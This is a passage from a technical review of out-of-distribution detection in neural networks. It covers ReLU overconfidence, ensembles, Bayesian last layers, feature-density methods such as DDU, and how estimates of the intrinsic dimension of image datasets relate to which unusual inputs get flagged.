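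Even when the data are curved, later layers might still produce directions that the training data don't constrain. According to the paper, if a hidden unit outputs zero for every training input, the weights leading out of it keep their prior distribution, given the earlier weights. When an unusual input activates such a unit, the unit's output is multiplied by random weights, just as the value of a bright corner pixel is.

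Whether a suitable unit exists depends on the network as well as the shape of the data. Suppose the training points form a complete ring and the unusual input is at its centre. A first-layer ReLU unit is active on one side of a straight line, and if that side contains the centre, it also contains at least half of the ring. So no first-layer unit can be active at the centre and zero on all the training data. A unit in a deeper layer can, but no theorem in either paper guarantees that training or sampling will produce one.

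## Why can a network be confident far from its training data, and does measuring distance help?

The half moons vary along both axes, so the data have no flat direction along which the first layers of an ensemble's members could differ. This helps explain why the members agree far from the data, but not why they are confident there. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) traced the confidence to the ReLU architecture.

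Even a logistic classifier with one input can be confident far from its training data. Suppose that training on two classes, with points near *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, gives *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−2*x*)) as the probability of the second class. This probability is 0.88 at *x* = 1 and 0.998 at *x* = 3. At *x* = 10, far from any training point, it differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, because the logit, 2*x*, keeps increasing linearly beyond the training data.

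### Straight lines far from the data

A ReLU unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. As long as the same units stay active, each layer computes only weighted sums and offsets, so the whole network reduces to

*f*(*x*) = **V***x* + **a**

where **V** has one row per class. The values of **V** and **a** change only where some unit switches on or off. These switches divide the input space into regions with flat sides, and a network with *N* hidden units has at most 2ᴺ of them, which is an enormous number but a finite one.

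Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray. Each region is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), so the ray can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class *k* is α(**v**ₖ·*x*) + *a*ₖ. As α grows, the logit of the class with the largest **v**ₖ·*x* increases relative to the others at a constant rate, and that class's softmax probability approaches 1.

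The proof assumes that the rows of **V** all differ, and it excludes the rare rays along which two classes tie exactly. Hein and colleagues consider the first condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. With this correction, the confidence still approaches 1, but more slowly.

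The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range and a ray soon leaves it. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor α until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. At α = 8.1, this leaves about 88% of the values at their maximum, so the images are mostly white, but they are valid inputs.

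To reduce overconfidence far from the training data, Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the version that made the network most confident, and trained the network to give every class the same probability on that version. For a CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images much more, barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852. Scaling up noise images by a factor α could still produce 99.9% confidence, and the median α needed was 45.

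### Averaging several networks

In 2021, Ulmer and Cinà's *Know Your Limits* extended the analysis to ensembles and other methods that average predictions. Their motivating example was hospitals, where patients' measurements can drift from those in the training data. They modeled this drift by letting one input coordinate grow without limit while the others stay fixed.

Their theorem assumes that every member is a ReLU network with a softmax, and that **V** contains no zeros in the last region the input enters, so every coordinate affects every logit. Under these assumptions, the uncertainty converges to a fixed value, whether it is measured by the highest softmax probability, predictive entropy, mutual information or class variance (the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over the classes). The theorem covers single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, samples from variational inference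 and deep ensembles.

The proof first shows, as above, that the input eventually stays in one region. In that region, the logits go to plus or minus infinity, so the softmax saturates and its gradient with respect to the input goes to zero. The gradient of an average of finitely many saturated predictions also goes to zero, as do the gradients of the four measures computed from them.

A matrix without zeros does not guarantee that the gradient vanishes. If all the logits rise at the same rate, the differences between them stay finite and the softmax never saturates. But the uncertainty approaches a constant along the ray even without this assumption about the matrix, because each logit eventually becomes a linear function of the growing coordinate. Either one class's probability approaches 1, or the classes tied for the highest slope share the probability in a fixed ratio.

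Uncertainty can still be high even if it settles at a fixed value. If an ensemble has five members and two classes, and every member has become certain, the average member entropy is zero. Mutual information then equals predictive entropy, and both depend only on how the members vote. A unanimous vote gives 0 nats, four against one gives 0.50, and three against two gives 0.67. A detector could easily flag the last two. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, but whether an ensemble detects a distant input depends on whether its members agree on the class.

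The shape of the data affects how much the angles of the ensemble members' decision boundaries vary. If the boundaries are roughly straight, their angles are what matter far from the data. If the boundaries cross near the data and their angles span 5°, the members disagree in only 10° of the 360° around them. If the angles span 60°, they disagree in a third of all directions. The theorem holds for the ensembles trained on both the half moons and the line dataset. On the half moons, the boundaries have nearly the same angle, so the members agree almost everywhere and the ensemble fails to detect most distant points. On the line dataset, the angles vary, so the members disagree above and below the line.

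Ulmer and Cinà illustrated their result on the half moons. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. The exceptions were along the decision boundaries, where small steps still changed the predictions. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, showed less of the problem, which fits the voting argument. Ulmer and Cinà left open exactly how diversity relates to the final level of uncertainty, and whether their results extend to discrete inputs, which cannot grow without limit, or to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many newer networks use.

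### What a Bayesian last layer guarantees

The certainty of a single ReLU network comes partly from treating its weights as known. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep its confidence below 1. The averaged probability in a last-layer Laplace approximation depends on *m*/√(1 + π*v*/8), where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the logit. Far along a ray, *m* grows in proportion to α, but so does the standard deviation √*v*, and the ratio levels off. For two classes, they proved that the confidence converges to at most

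1 / (1 + exp(−‖**μ**‖ / √(πλ_min/8)))

Here **μ** is the mean of the last layer's weights, and λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance, is the variance in the direction that the data determine best. The approximation doesn't move the decision boundary, so the network remains as accurate as before.

The logistic example shows how little this may do for detection. Let the slope have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability is then 0.845 at *x* = 1 and 0.959 at *x* = 10, and it never exceeds 0.961. The model is no longer nearly certain about the far input, but it is still more confident about it than about the familiar one. Any confidence threshold that accepts the input at 1 also accepts every input to its right. Raising the standard deviation to 4 lowers the two probabilities to 0.677 and 0.689 without changing their order. The same is true along any ray from the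 origin in a network without offsets, because its features scale exactly with the input. Detection requires the network to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones, and a bound on confidence does not ensure this.

An unusual input can still stand out if it lies in a direction where the logit's variance is large compared with its mean. In the experiments this often happened with scaled noise, but not always:

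| Familiar data | Unusual inputs | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Noise scaled by 100 | 0.113 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Noise scaled by 2,000 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| MNIST, ten classes | Noise scaled by 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| MNIST, ten classes | Handwritten letters | 0.892 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 |

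An AUROC near zero means the network is more confident about noise than about nearly all familiar images. For MNIST, the last-layer approximation hardly changed the AUROC. A Laplace approximation over all the layers, which takes more computation, reached 0.973, so not all Bayesian methods fail this way. The proof covers only two classes, and the last-layer result is a reason not to assume it carries over to ten classes.

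On real images from other datasets, the last-layer approximation improved every AUROC in the comparison, but by less than 0.03. The test on scaled noise was also favourable to the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to choose the variance of the prior. A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar inputs.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, then removed the remaining confidence in the limit. They add a random function to the network's output, drawn from a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units spread over the input space. For an input with *N* coordinates, the added variance is

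(σ²/3*N*) Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ|³

The standard deviation now grows as α^1.5 while the mean still grows as α, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation shrinks towards zero and the prediction approaches equal probabilities for every class. The method works on an already trained network and hardly affects predictions near the origin, where the designer places the data.

However, the added variance depends only on the size of each coordinate, not on where the training points lie. A picture of a shirt has pixel values in the same range as a picture of a digit, so the added variance should do little to distinguish them. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the Gaussian process to the network's internal representations, which can help only if the network represents the shirt and the digit differently.

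### From distant inputs to distant features

Some classifiers do lose confidence everywhere far from their data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the *N* training points:

*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σₗ *a*ₖₗ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ₗ‖²)

Far from every training point, the bumps fade, the logits approach zero, and the softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues also work out how far away a point must be for this to happen. With two classes, γ = 1 and coefficients *a*ₖₗ that differ between the classes by 100 in total, both probabilities are within 0.01 of one half at any point more than about 2.92 from the nearest training example. This guarantee holds whether the data fill the input space or lie on a thin surface, because it depends only on distance.

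Distances between raw images are a poor basis for classifying them. According to van Amersfoort and colleagues, older kernel methods never scaled to high-dimensional data because nobody had kernels that worked well on it. DUQ and SNGP instead measure distance between features that a deep network has learned. But the guarantee covers only inputs whose features are far from those of the training data, and an unusual input may have ordinary features.

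A network can give an unusual input the same features as a familiar one, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. If a cat–dog classifier gives an aeroplane the same features as a cat, the distance between those features is zero, and no later calculation on them can tell the two inputs apart. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, since discarding information that doesn't help separate the known classes may even improve accuracy.

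To prevent collapse, a designer can try to make the network *f* roughly preserve distances:

*L*₁‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*₂‖*x* − *x*′‖

with *L*₁ greater than zero. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small changes to an input from moving its features a long way. A function that satisfies both is bi-Lipschitz. DUQ's gradient penalty only pushes towards this property, whereas SNGP's normalised residual layers guarantee it if the correction in each layer stretches distances by a factor below one.

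In practice, researchers often relax that condition. In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues let each layer's weights stretch a vector by a factor of up to 3, chosen by cross-validation. With a factor of 1 or more, a residual layer's correction can cancel its input, so the normalisation no longer guarantees the lower limit. If such a network avoids collapse, it does so for another reason, or because training happens not to produce a correction that cancels the input.

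### Density in feature space

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues introduced, keeps the ordinary softmax and adds a separate measure of familiarity. They train a residual network with spectral normalisation in the usual way. Then, in one pass through the training data, they compute the mean **μ**_c and covariance **Σ**_c of the features of each class, together with the share π_c of examples that belong to it. The density at the features *z* of a new input is

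*q*(*z*) = Σ_c π_c *N*(*z*; **μ**_c, **Σ**_c)

Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax indicates aleatoric uncertainty. Using both measures distinguishes the aeroplane from the scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and it requires no unusual inputs during training.

DDU is closely related to an older score, the Mahalanobis distance from the features to the mean of a class:

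*d*_c(*z*)² = (*z* − **μ**_c)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (*z* − **μ**_c)

The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the covariance measures each displacement in units of the training features' spread in that direction. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 0.1, a displacement of 1 counts as 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. The logarithm of each Gaussian in the DDU formula is −*d*_c²/2 minus a term for the volume of the class, so the main practical difference is that DDU fits a covariance for each class, while the older method shares one across all classes. In a comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, separate covariances had an AUROC of 0.913 on CIFAR-100, against 0.829 for a shared one. On house numbers, the shared covariance was slightly better, at 0.984 against 0.979.

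The Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary, whereas a MAP network ignores directions in which its inputs never varied. If the features don't vary at all along some direction, the covariance has no inverse, and whoever builds the detector has to add a small constant or drop the direction. Adding the constant makes the detector react very strongly to a departure along that direction, while dropping the direction makes it ignore the departure.

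To show the effect of collapse, Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on a mixture of ordinary and deliberately ambiguous digits, and used pictures of clothing as the unusual inputs. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 for all three, because many ambiguous digits had as much entropy as the clothing. Feature density used the same formula each time, but its AUROC depended on the network's features. It was 0.714 with LeNet, a small early convolutional network, 0.890 with the deeper VGG-16, and 0.999 with a residual network that used spectral normalisation.

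### Do the constraints cause the gains?

Those three networks differ in much more than their treatment of distance, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested one architecture with and without spectral normalisation. The table gives the AUROC of feature density for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

| Network | Spectral normalisation | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
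|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | No | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Wide residual network | Yes | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| VGG-16, without residual layers | No | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| VGG-16, without residual layers | Yes | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, spectral normalisation raised the residual network's AUROC by at most 0.018 and made almost no difference to VGG-16. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it raised the residual network's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.831 on Tiny ImageNet but left it at 0.875 on house numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that the residual connections contribute more than the normalisation does, because they make the features sensitive to the input. That is plausible, but the residual network also classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than VGG-16 (96.0% against 93.6%), and better features in general could explain its advantage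 in detecting unusual inputs. Adding residual connections to VGG-16 and changing nothing else would be a cleaner test.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether constraining distances more strongly gives better uncertainty estimates. They trained DUQ, SNGP, DDU and MIR on MNIST with various strengths of regularisation, then measured how well the uncertainty separated correct predictions from wrong ones on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty went with worse results (a correlation of −0.83). The correlations for SNGP and DDU were weaker, with absolute values of 0.58 and 0.30. Only MIR clearly improved with stronger regularisation (0.76). Instead of constraining distances, MIR trains a second network to reconstruct the image from the features, so that the features can't discard too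 much information.

Rotated digits are an awkward test, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9 and its original label is wrong. But Postels and colleagues also report that, for methods that constrain distance to improve OOD detection, regularisation strength did not correlate strongly with detection performance. Together with the small effect of spectral normalisation in the table, this makes it doubtful that preserving distance is the main reason these methods work. In 2026, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues similarly concluded that the quality of the features limited detection in their ensembles of last layers.

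Postels and colleagues also found that detecting unusual inputs and anticipating mistakes are different abilities. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they computed the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from correct ones:

| Method | AUROC for finding mistakes |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 |
| SNGP | 0.833 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 |
| DUQ | 0.773 |
| DDU | 0.673 |

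In driving-simulator scenes with changing daylight and rain, where the network labelled every pixel, DDU's AUROC was 0.467, which is worse than chance, while softmax entropy reached 0.854. Postels and colleagues explain that an input's position in feature space reflects much besides whether the prediction is correct. A road at dusk has unusual features even where the network labels it correctly, so under covariate shift a method can measure familiarity well and still be a poor guide to reliability. SNGP did better, and was the only single-pass method to derive its uncertainty from its predictions.

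### Should a network preserve distances between pixels?

The inequality above requires a choice of distance in the input space. Spectral normalisation implies the L2 distance between pixel values, which often doesn't match how similar images look to people. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a vertical line of 20 white pixels on a black background, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes the brightness of 40 pixels by 1, which is a distance of √40, or about 6.3. Adding a bar of 8 white pixels at the top, which could turn the 1 into a 7, is a distance of only √8, or about 2.8. A network that preserved pixel distances faithfully would place the shifted 1 farther from the original than the 7. Postels and colleagues suggest that stronger constraints don't reliably help because L2 distances are not meaningful for high-dimensional data such as images.

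A constraint on distance can also conflict with the task. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a dataset with two inputs, each usually within a few units of zero, in which the label depends only on the sign of the first. The input (1, 1,000) is certainly out-of-distribution, but the right response depends on what the second input measures. If it is a medical measurement, someone should look at the patient, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network can rightly ignore it. The labels are equally consistent with both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies. Forcing the network to represent the second input makes the extreme value detectable in either case, but it may also make accurate classification harder.

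For images, people do know some changes that should not matter, and van Amersfoort and colleagues recommend building this knowledge into the architecture. Convolutional layers, for example, reduce the effect of the sideways shift. Whether other changes matter depends on how the network is used. Faint static across a photograph is irrelevant to someone sorting pictures of animals, but it may be the first sign of a failing camera on a vehicle.

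A typical network cannot preserve all pixel distances. It reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to a few hundred features, and any continuous function from a larger number of independent coordinates to a smaller number gives some different inputs identical outputs. But if the images lie near a manifold whose intrinsic dimension is well below the number of features, a network can give different features to every image on the manifold. It can then lose only information about how inputs depart from the manifold, and its architecture and training determine which departures still change the features.

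## Does the measured geometry of real data predict which inputs are flagged?

Penrod and colleagues relied on earlier literature for the claim that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, and didn't estimate any dimensions themselves. One paper they cited, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), estimated the intrinsic dimension of seven image datasets. If co-dimension determines which methods detect unusual inputs, a designer should be able to use estimates like these to predict whether an ensemble will work on a new dataset.

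### Two ways to estimate intrinsic dimension

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In *d* dimensions the factor is 2ᵈ. If the data are spread evenly around a point *x*, the number of data points within a radius *r* of it also grows as *r*ᵈ, so one can infer *d* from how quickly the neighbours accumulate. The nearest-neighbour maximum-likelihood estimator, which Pope and colleagues take from Levina and Bickel, does this with the distances *T*₁, …, *T*ₖ from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours:

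*m̂*ₖ(*x*) = [(1/(*k* − 1)) Σⱼ ln(*T*ₖ(*x*)/*T*ⱼ(*x*))]⁻¹, with *j* running from 1 to *k* − 1

Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other three and taking logarithms gives 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105. Their average is 0.341, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.341, or about 2.9. If the distances are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, the average falls to 0.059 and the estimate rises to about 17. Nearly equal distances give a high estimate because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so a point's nearest neighbours are all about equally far away.

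An estimate from four neighbours is very noisy, so Pope and colleagues combine the estimates for many points by averaging their inverses and then inverting the average. For the two points above, this gives 5.0, whereas averaging the estimates directly would give about 10.

Local principal component analysis (local PCA) takes the points near *x*, finds the perpendicular directions in which they vary most, and counts the directions with substantial variance. On a smooth surface without noise, the variance should drop sharply after the *d*th direction. In practice, the result depends on what counts as near. Take a circle of radius 1 whose points are scattered across the line with a standard deviation of 0.05:

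| Neighbourhood | Variance along the circle | Variance across it | Apparent dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the point | 0.003 | 0.003 | 2 |
| Within 0.5 of the point | 0.083 | 0.004 | 1 |
| The whole circle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

(In the last row, the two variances are along the horizontal and vertical axes.) The scatter dominates at the smallest scale and the curvature at the largest. Only the middle scale gives the expected answer. The number of neighbours *k* similarly sets the scale for the maximum-likelihood estimator.

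### Estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Pope and colleagues obtained the following estimates:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Estimate with *k* = 3 | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| Estimate with *k* = 5 | 11 | 21 | 38 |
| Estimate with *k* = 10 | 12 | 25 | 43 |
| Estimate with *k* = 20 | 13 | 26 | 43 |

Pope and colleagues checked the estimator with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into an image. They generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, and let only some of the 128 input numbers vary. The intrinsic dimension of the pictures cannot exceed the number of inputs that vary. When 10 inputs varied, the estimates settled near 10. When 64 varied, the estimates never exceeded 33, and varying all 128 did not raise them further. The true dimension of these pictures may be below 128. In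 another test, they added random noise in 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10, so the dataset had at least 2,560 dimensions, but the estimates were between 136 and 197. Noise in 256 directions raised them only to between 20 and 28. The original photographs, with an estimate of 26, could therefore have a true dimension in the hundreds, at least if the additional directions have little variance.

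Other estimators give quite different values. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 7, 11 and 96 from three alternatives, but considered them unreliable because all three had failed on the generated dogs. A newer approach uses a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images. Near a manifold, the model's correction to a slightly noisy image points straight back to the manifold. The corrections for many noisy copies of an image therefore reveal the off-manifold directions, and subtracting the number of these directions from the ambient dimension gives the intrinsic dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports that this approach gave between 66 and 152 for the different digits of MNIST, about five to eleven times the nearest-neighbour values.

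Huang and colleagues also found that image contrast can distort an estimate of intrinsic dimension. They used DANCo, an estimator that combines the distances to a point's neighbours with the angles between them. For ImageNet photographs of koalas, DANCo gave 24.9 before they rescaled every photograph to the same average brightness and contrast, and 72.2 afterwards. Smoothly rescaling images cannot add independent directions of variation, so at least one estimate must be far off.

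### Uneven shapes and noise

Researchers often test dimension estimators on spheres and other regular shapes. In *HomID*, Das, Iosue and Albert (2025) used shapes of known dimension that bend more in some directions than in others. The maximum-likelihood estimator was wrong by 19% on average and local PCA by 12%. On four of the five families of shapes, the six estimators they tested generally did worse than on spheres of the same dimensions. Stretching a sphere unevenly also increased the errors. This affects local PCA because it estimates dimension by counting the directions before the sharpest drop in variance. If a three-dimensional surface has local variances of 1, 1 and 0.02 along its own directions, and curvature adds 0.002 in a fourth, the sharpest drop comes after the second direction, so local PCA estimates 2 dimensions instead of 3.

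The best estimator for one set of shapes may be the worst for another. On 24 manifolds without noise, Huang and colleagues found that DANCo had the lowest average error of ten estimators, at 6%, and local PCA the highest, at 50%. In tests by Das and colleagues, DANCo had the highest average error, at 122%, mostly because of one family of shapes. Noise also increases the error. When Huang and colleagues added noise equal to 40% of the typical distance to a neighbour, DANCo's error rose from 7% to 28%.

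Das and colleagues don't claim to have shown that uneven bending causes the errors. When they stretched MNIST further, its maximum-likelihood estimate hardly changed, but we can't infer from this how accurate the original estimate was. I give more weight to the disagreement between methods on the same images, because a 19% error would still leave the MNIST estimate near 13, while the diffusion estimates differ from that by up to a factor of eleven.

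### What the estimates imply about random changes

Some conclusions hold even with errors this large. A random change to an image, such as static from a camera, has no preferred direction, so each of *D* perpendicular directions receives on average 1/*D* of its squared length. If *d* of these directions are tangent to the data manifold, the expected share that leaves the tangent space is

(*D* − *d*)/*D*

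Most of a small random change to an image is off-manifold, whichever estimate of *d* is used. The off-manifold share is 98.3% for MNIST, with *D* = 784 and *d* = 13, and still 80.6% with the highest diffusion estimate, *d* = 152. It is 99.2% for CIFAR-10 with *d* = 26, and 99.97% for ImageNet with *d* = 43.

This supports Penrod and colleagues' assumption that images have a high co-dimension, but it does not show that a network will detect the change. The result about unconstrained first-layer weights requires directions in which the data do not vary, and a curved manifold can have a high co-dimension without having any such directions. An unusual photograph is also not just a familiar one with static added, so the formula does not show whether a picture of a shirt or an unfamiliar animal departs from the training data in a direction the network responds to.

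The formula also shows a problem with using co-dimension to choose a method. Every image dataset in the table has a high co-dimension, so the 2022 claim predicts successful detection for all of them. It therefore can't explain why detection succeeds on one pair of datasets and not on another.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, show how much can vary while the dataset stays the same. They took 56 networks with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet but with different training strategies, and tested 21 detection methods on eight sets of OOD images. Detection at first improved with accuracy on familiar images, then got worse as more advanced training raised accuracy further. No detection method was best for every network. The intrinsic dimension of ImageNet was the same for all 56 networks, so it can't account for these differences. (Some training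 strategies distort or blend the training images, which may change the geometry of what the network sees. But then measuring the original dataset would not be enough.)

Where the unusual inputs lie also matters. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) trained networks on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as out-of-distribution images. These were much harder to detect than images from other datasets, which the paper attributes to the two groups of classes lying on the same manifold. However, it did not measure the manifold. It also found that detection generally became harder as the two datasets became more statistically similar, so similarity alone could explain the result.

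### Unusual galaxies with high intrinsic dimension

Even if the dimension of a whole dataset is a poor guide, the local dimension around a single input might help to identify unusual ones. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025) compared local dimension with the output of a Bayesian network sampled by HMC. The network was trained on only 584 labelled images to classify radio galaxies into two types according to where they are brightest. They then applied it to sources with an angular size above 20 arcseconds from Radio Galaxy Zoo, a catalogue of about 100,000 classifications by volunteers. Each image had 72 by 72 pixels.

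For each source, they computed the energy score from the logits *f*ₖ:

*E*(*x*) = −ln Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ(*x*))

Unlike the softmax, the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 4 and 0 give the same softmax as logits of −6 and −10, but the energy is −4.0 for the first pair and 6.0 for the second. A high energy usually indicates an unfamiliar input. Each source had 200 energies, one from each sampled network. Font-Quer Roset and colleagues sorted the sources into eight intervals by how many standard deviations each source's mean energy was from the catalogue average. The table gives three of their estimates of intrinsic dimension for each interval.

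| Interval | Maximum likelihood, 5 neighbours | Maximum likelihood, 20 neighbours | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| 6 | 21.7 | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 40.0 | 38.0 | 17.9 |

The maximum-likelihood estimates more than quadruple, while the local PCA estimates level off after the fourth interval. Estimates from a diffusion model also rose and were much larger throughout. Probabilistic PCA, which produces one estimate per group, fell instead, from 4,357 in the first interval to 3,638 in the second. The other intervals had too few sources to apply it. The paper concludes that sources the network identified as OOD have a higher intrinsic dimension, and suggests that noise in radio images may explain why the diffusion estimates exceed those for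 natural images. It found no strong relationship between dimension and a source's signal-to-noise ratio.

This is a correlation between two model-based scores on one catalogue. The study had no independent labels showing which sources were truly unusual, and it did not measure how well either score detects them. The definition of the intervals also does not specify whether they include sources with unusually low energy, which the network would normally treat as familiar.

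The maximum-likelihood estimates may partly reflect how isolated a point is. If a point lies far from all the others, with its nearest neighbours at distances of 10, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, the formula gives a dimension of 51, even if all the points lie in a plane. The estimate is high because the neighbours are almost equally far away, as they would be in a high-dimensional space. Isolation is useful for detection, but in this case the estimate does not measure the dimension of a manifold. Isolation can't fully explain the result for the galaxies, because the diffusion estimates do not depend on neighbours.

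### When low dimension is the warning sign

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in generative models, which learn a probability density over images. A model trained on clothing gives handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, but never generates digits. They explain that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny.

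The example has two Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. The familiar cluster is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and narrow in the third, with standard deviation ε. The unfamiliar cluster is wide in only one direction and contains a small share δ of the probability. Its peak density is higher than the familiar cluster's when ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, it is about ten times as high, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the unfamiliar cluster.

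Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input as familiar only if both its density and its local dimension are high. They estimate the dimension from the manifold the generative model has learned, not from distances to training points, so an input's isolation does not raise the estimate in the same way. Their explanation applies when the OOD images are simpler than the training images, such as digits given to a model trained on clothing. For the radio galaxies, high dimension indicated an unusual input instead. A designer therefore can't decide which values to flag without knowing how the dimension was estimated and what kind of unusual input to expect.

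### Local dimension in street scenes

Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *SupLID*, used local dimension to find unfamiliar objects in street scenes. Their network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or car. SupLID leaves the network unchanged and works in several steps:

1. It divides the image into small regions of about 200 pixels each and represents each region by the network's features, a list of 304 numbers.
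2. From the training images, it stores the 400 regions of each class with the lowest local dimension, on the assumption that these are the most typical.
3. It multiplies each stored feature vector by that region's own local dimension. This deliberately distorts the reference set so that familiar regions should have a higher dimension relative to it than unfamiliar ones.
4. For each region of a new image, it estimates the dimension from distances to the distorted set and multiplies it by the network's confidence, here based on the energy score. A low product indicates an unfamiliar region.

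The table gives averages over five benchmarks. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar pixels flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Score | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.884 | 40.3% |
| Energy, averaged over regions | 0.887 | 40.1% |
| Local dimension alone | 0.809 | 54.2% |
| Energy combined with average neighbour distance | 0.897 | 38.9% |
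| SupLID | 0.916 | 33.3% |

Local dimension was a poor detector by itself, but it improved the energy score more than neighbour distance did. SupLID cut the false-alarm rate from 67.5% to 44.6% on a benchmark of unusual objects in varied surroundings, but raised it from 41.8% to 50.1% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which contains real road hazards. It also worsened detection for some networks that had already been retrained to detect unfamiliar objects. With PEBAL, one such network, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.2% on a benchmark of artificially inserted objects.

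These experiments are good evidence that local geometry contains information that a classifier's confidence does not. But SupLID measures the geometry of a network's features, while the 2022 argument concerns the geometry of the inputs. A different network would give the same photographs different features, and therefore different local dimensions.

### An experiment that would isolate co-dimension

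No published study appears to have varied co-dimension while holding everything else fixed and measured the effect on uncertainty. Nor does anyone seem to have tested the 2022 claim across a range of real datasets with measured dimensions. A small experiment could test the central idea. Start with half moons that have enough scatter to fill a two-dimensional region, and add a third coordinate in one of three ways:

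| Third coordinate | Intrinsic dimension | Co-dimension | Dimension of linear span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *x*₁² + *x*₂² | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Independent random numbers | 3 | 0 | 3 |

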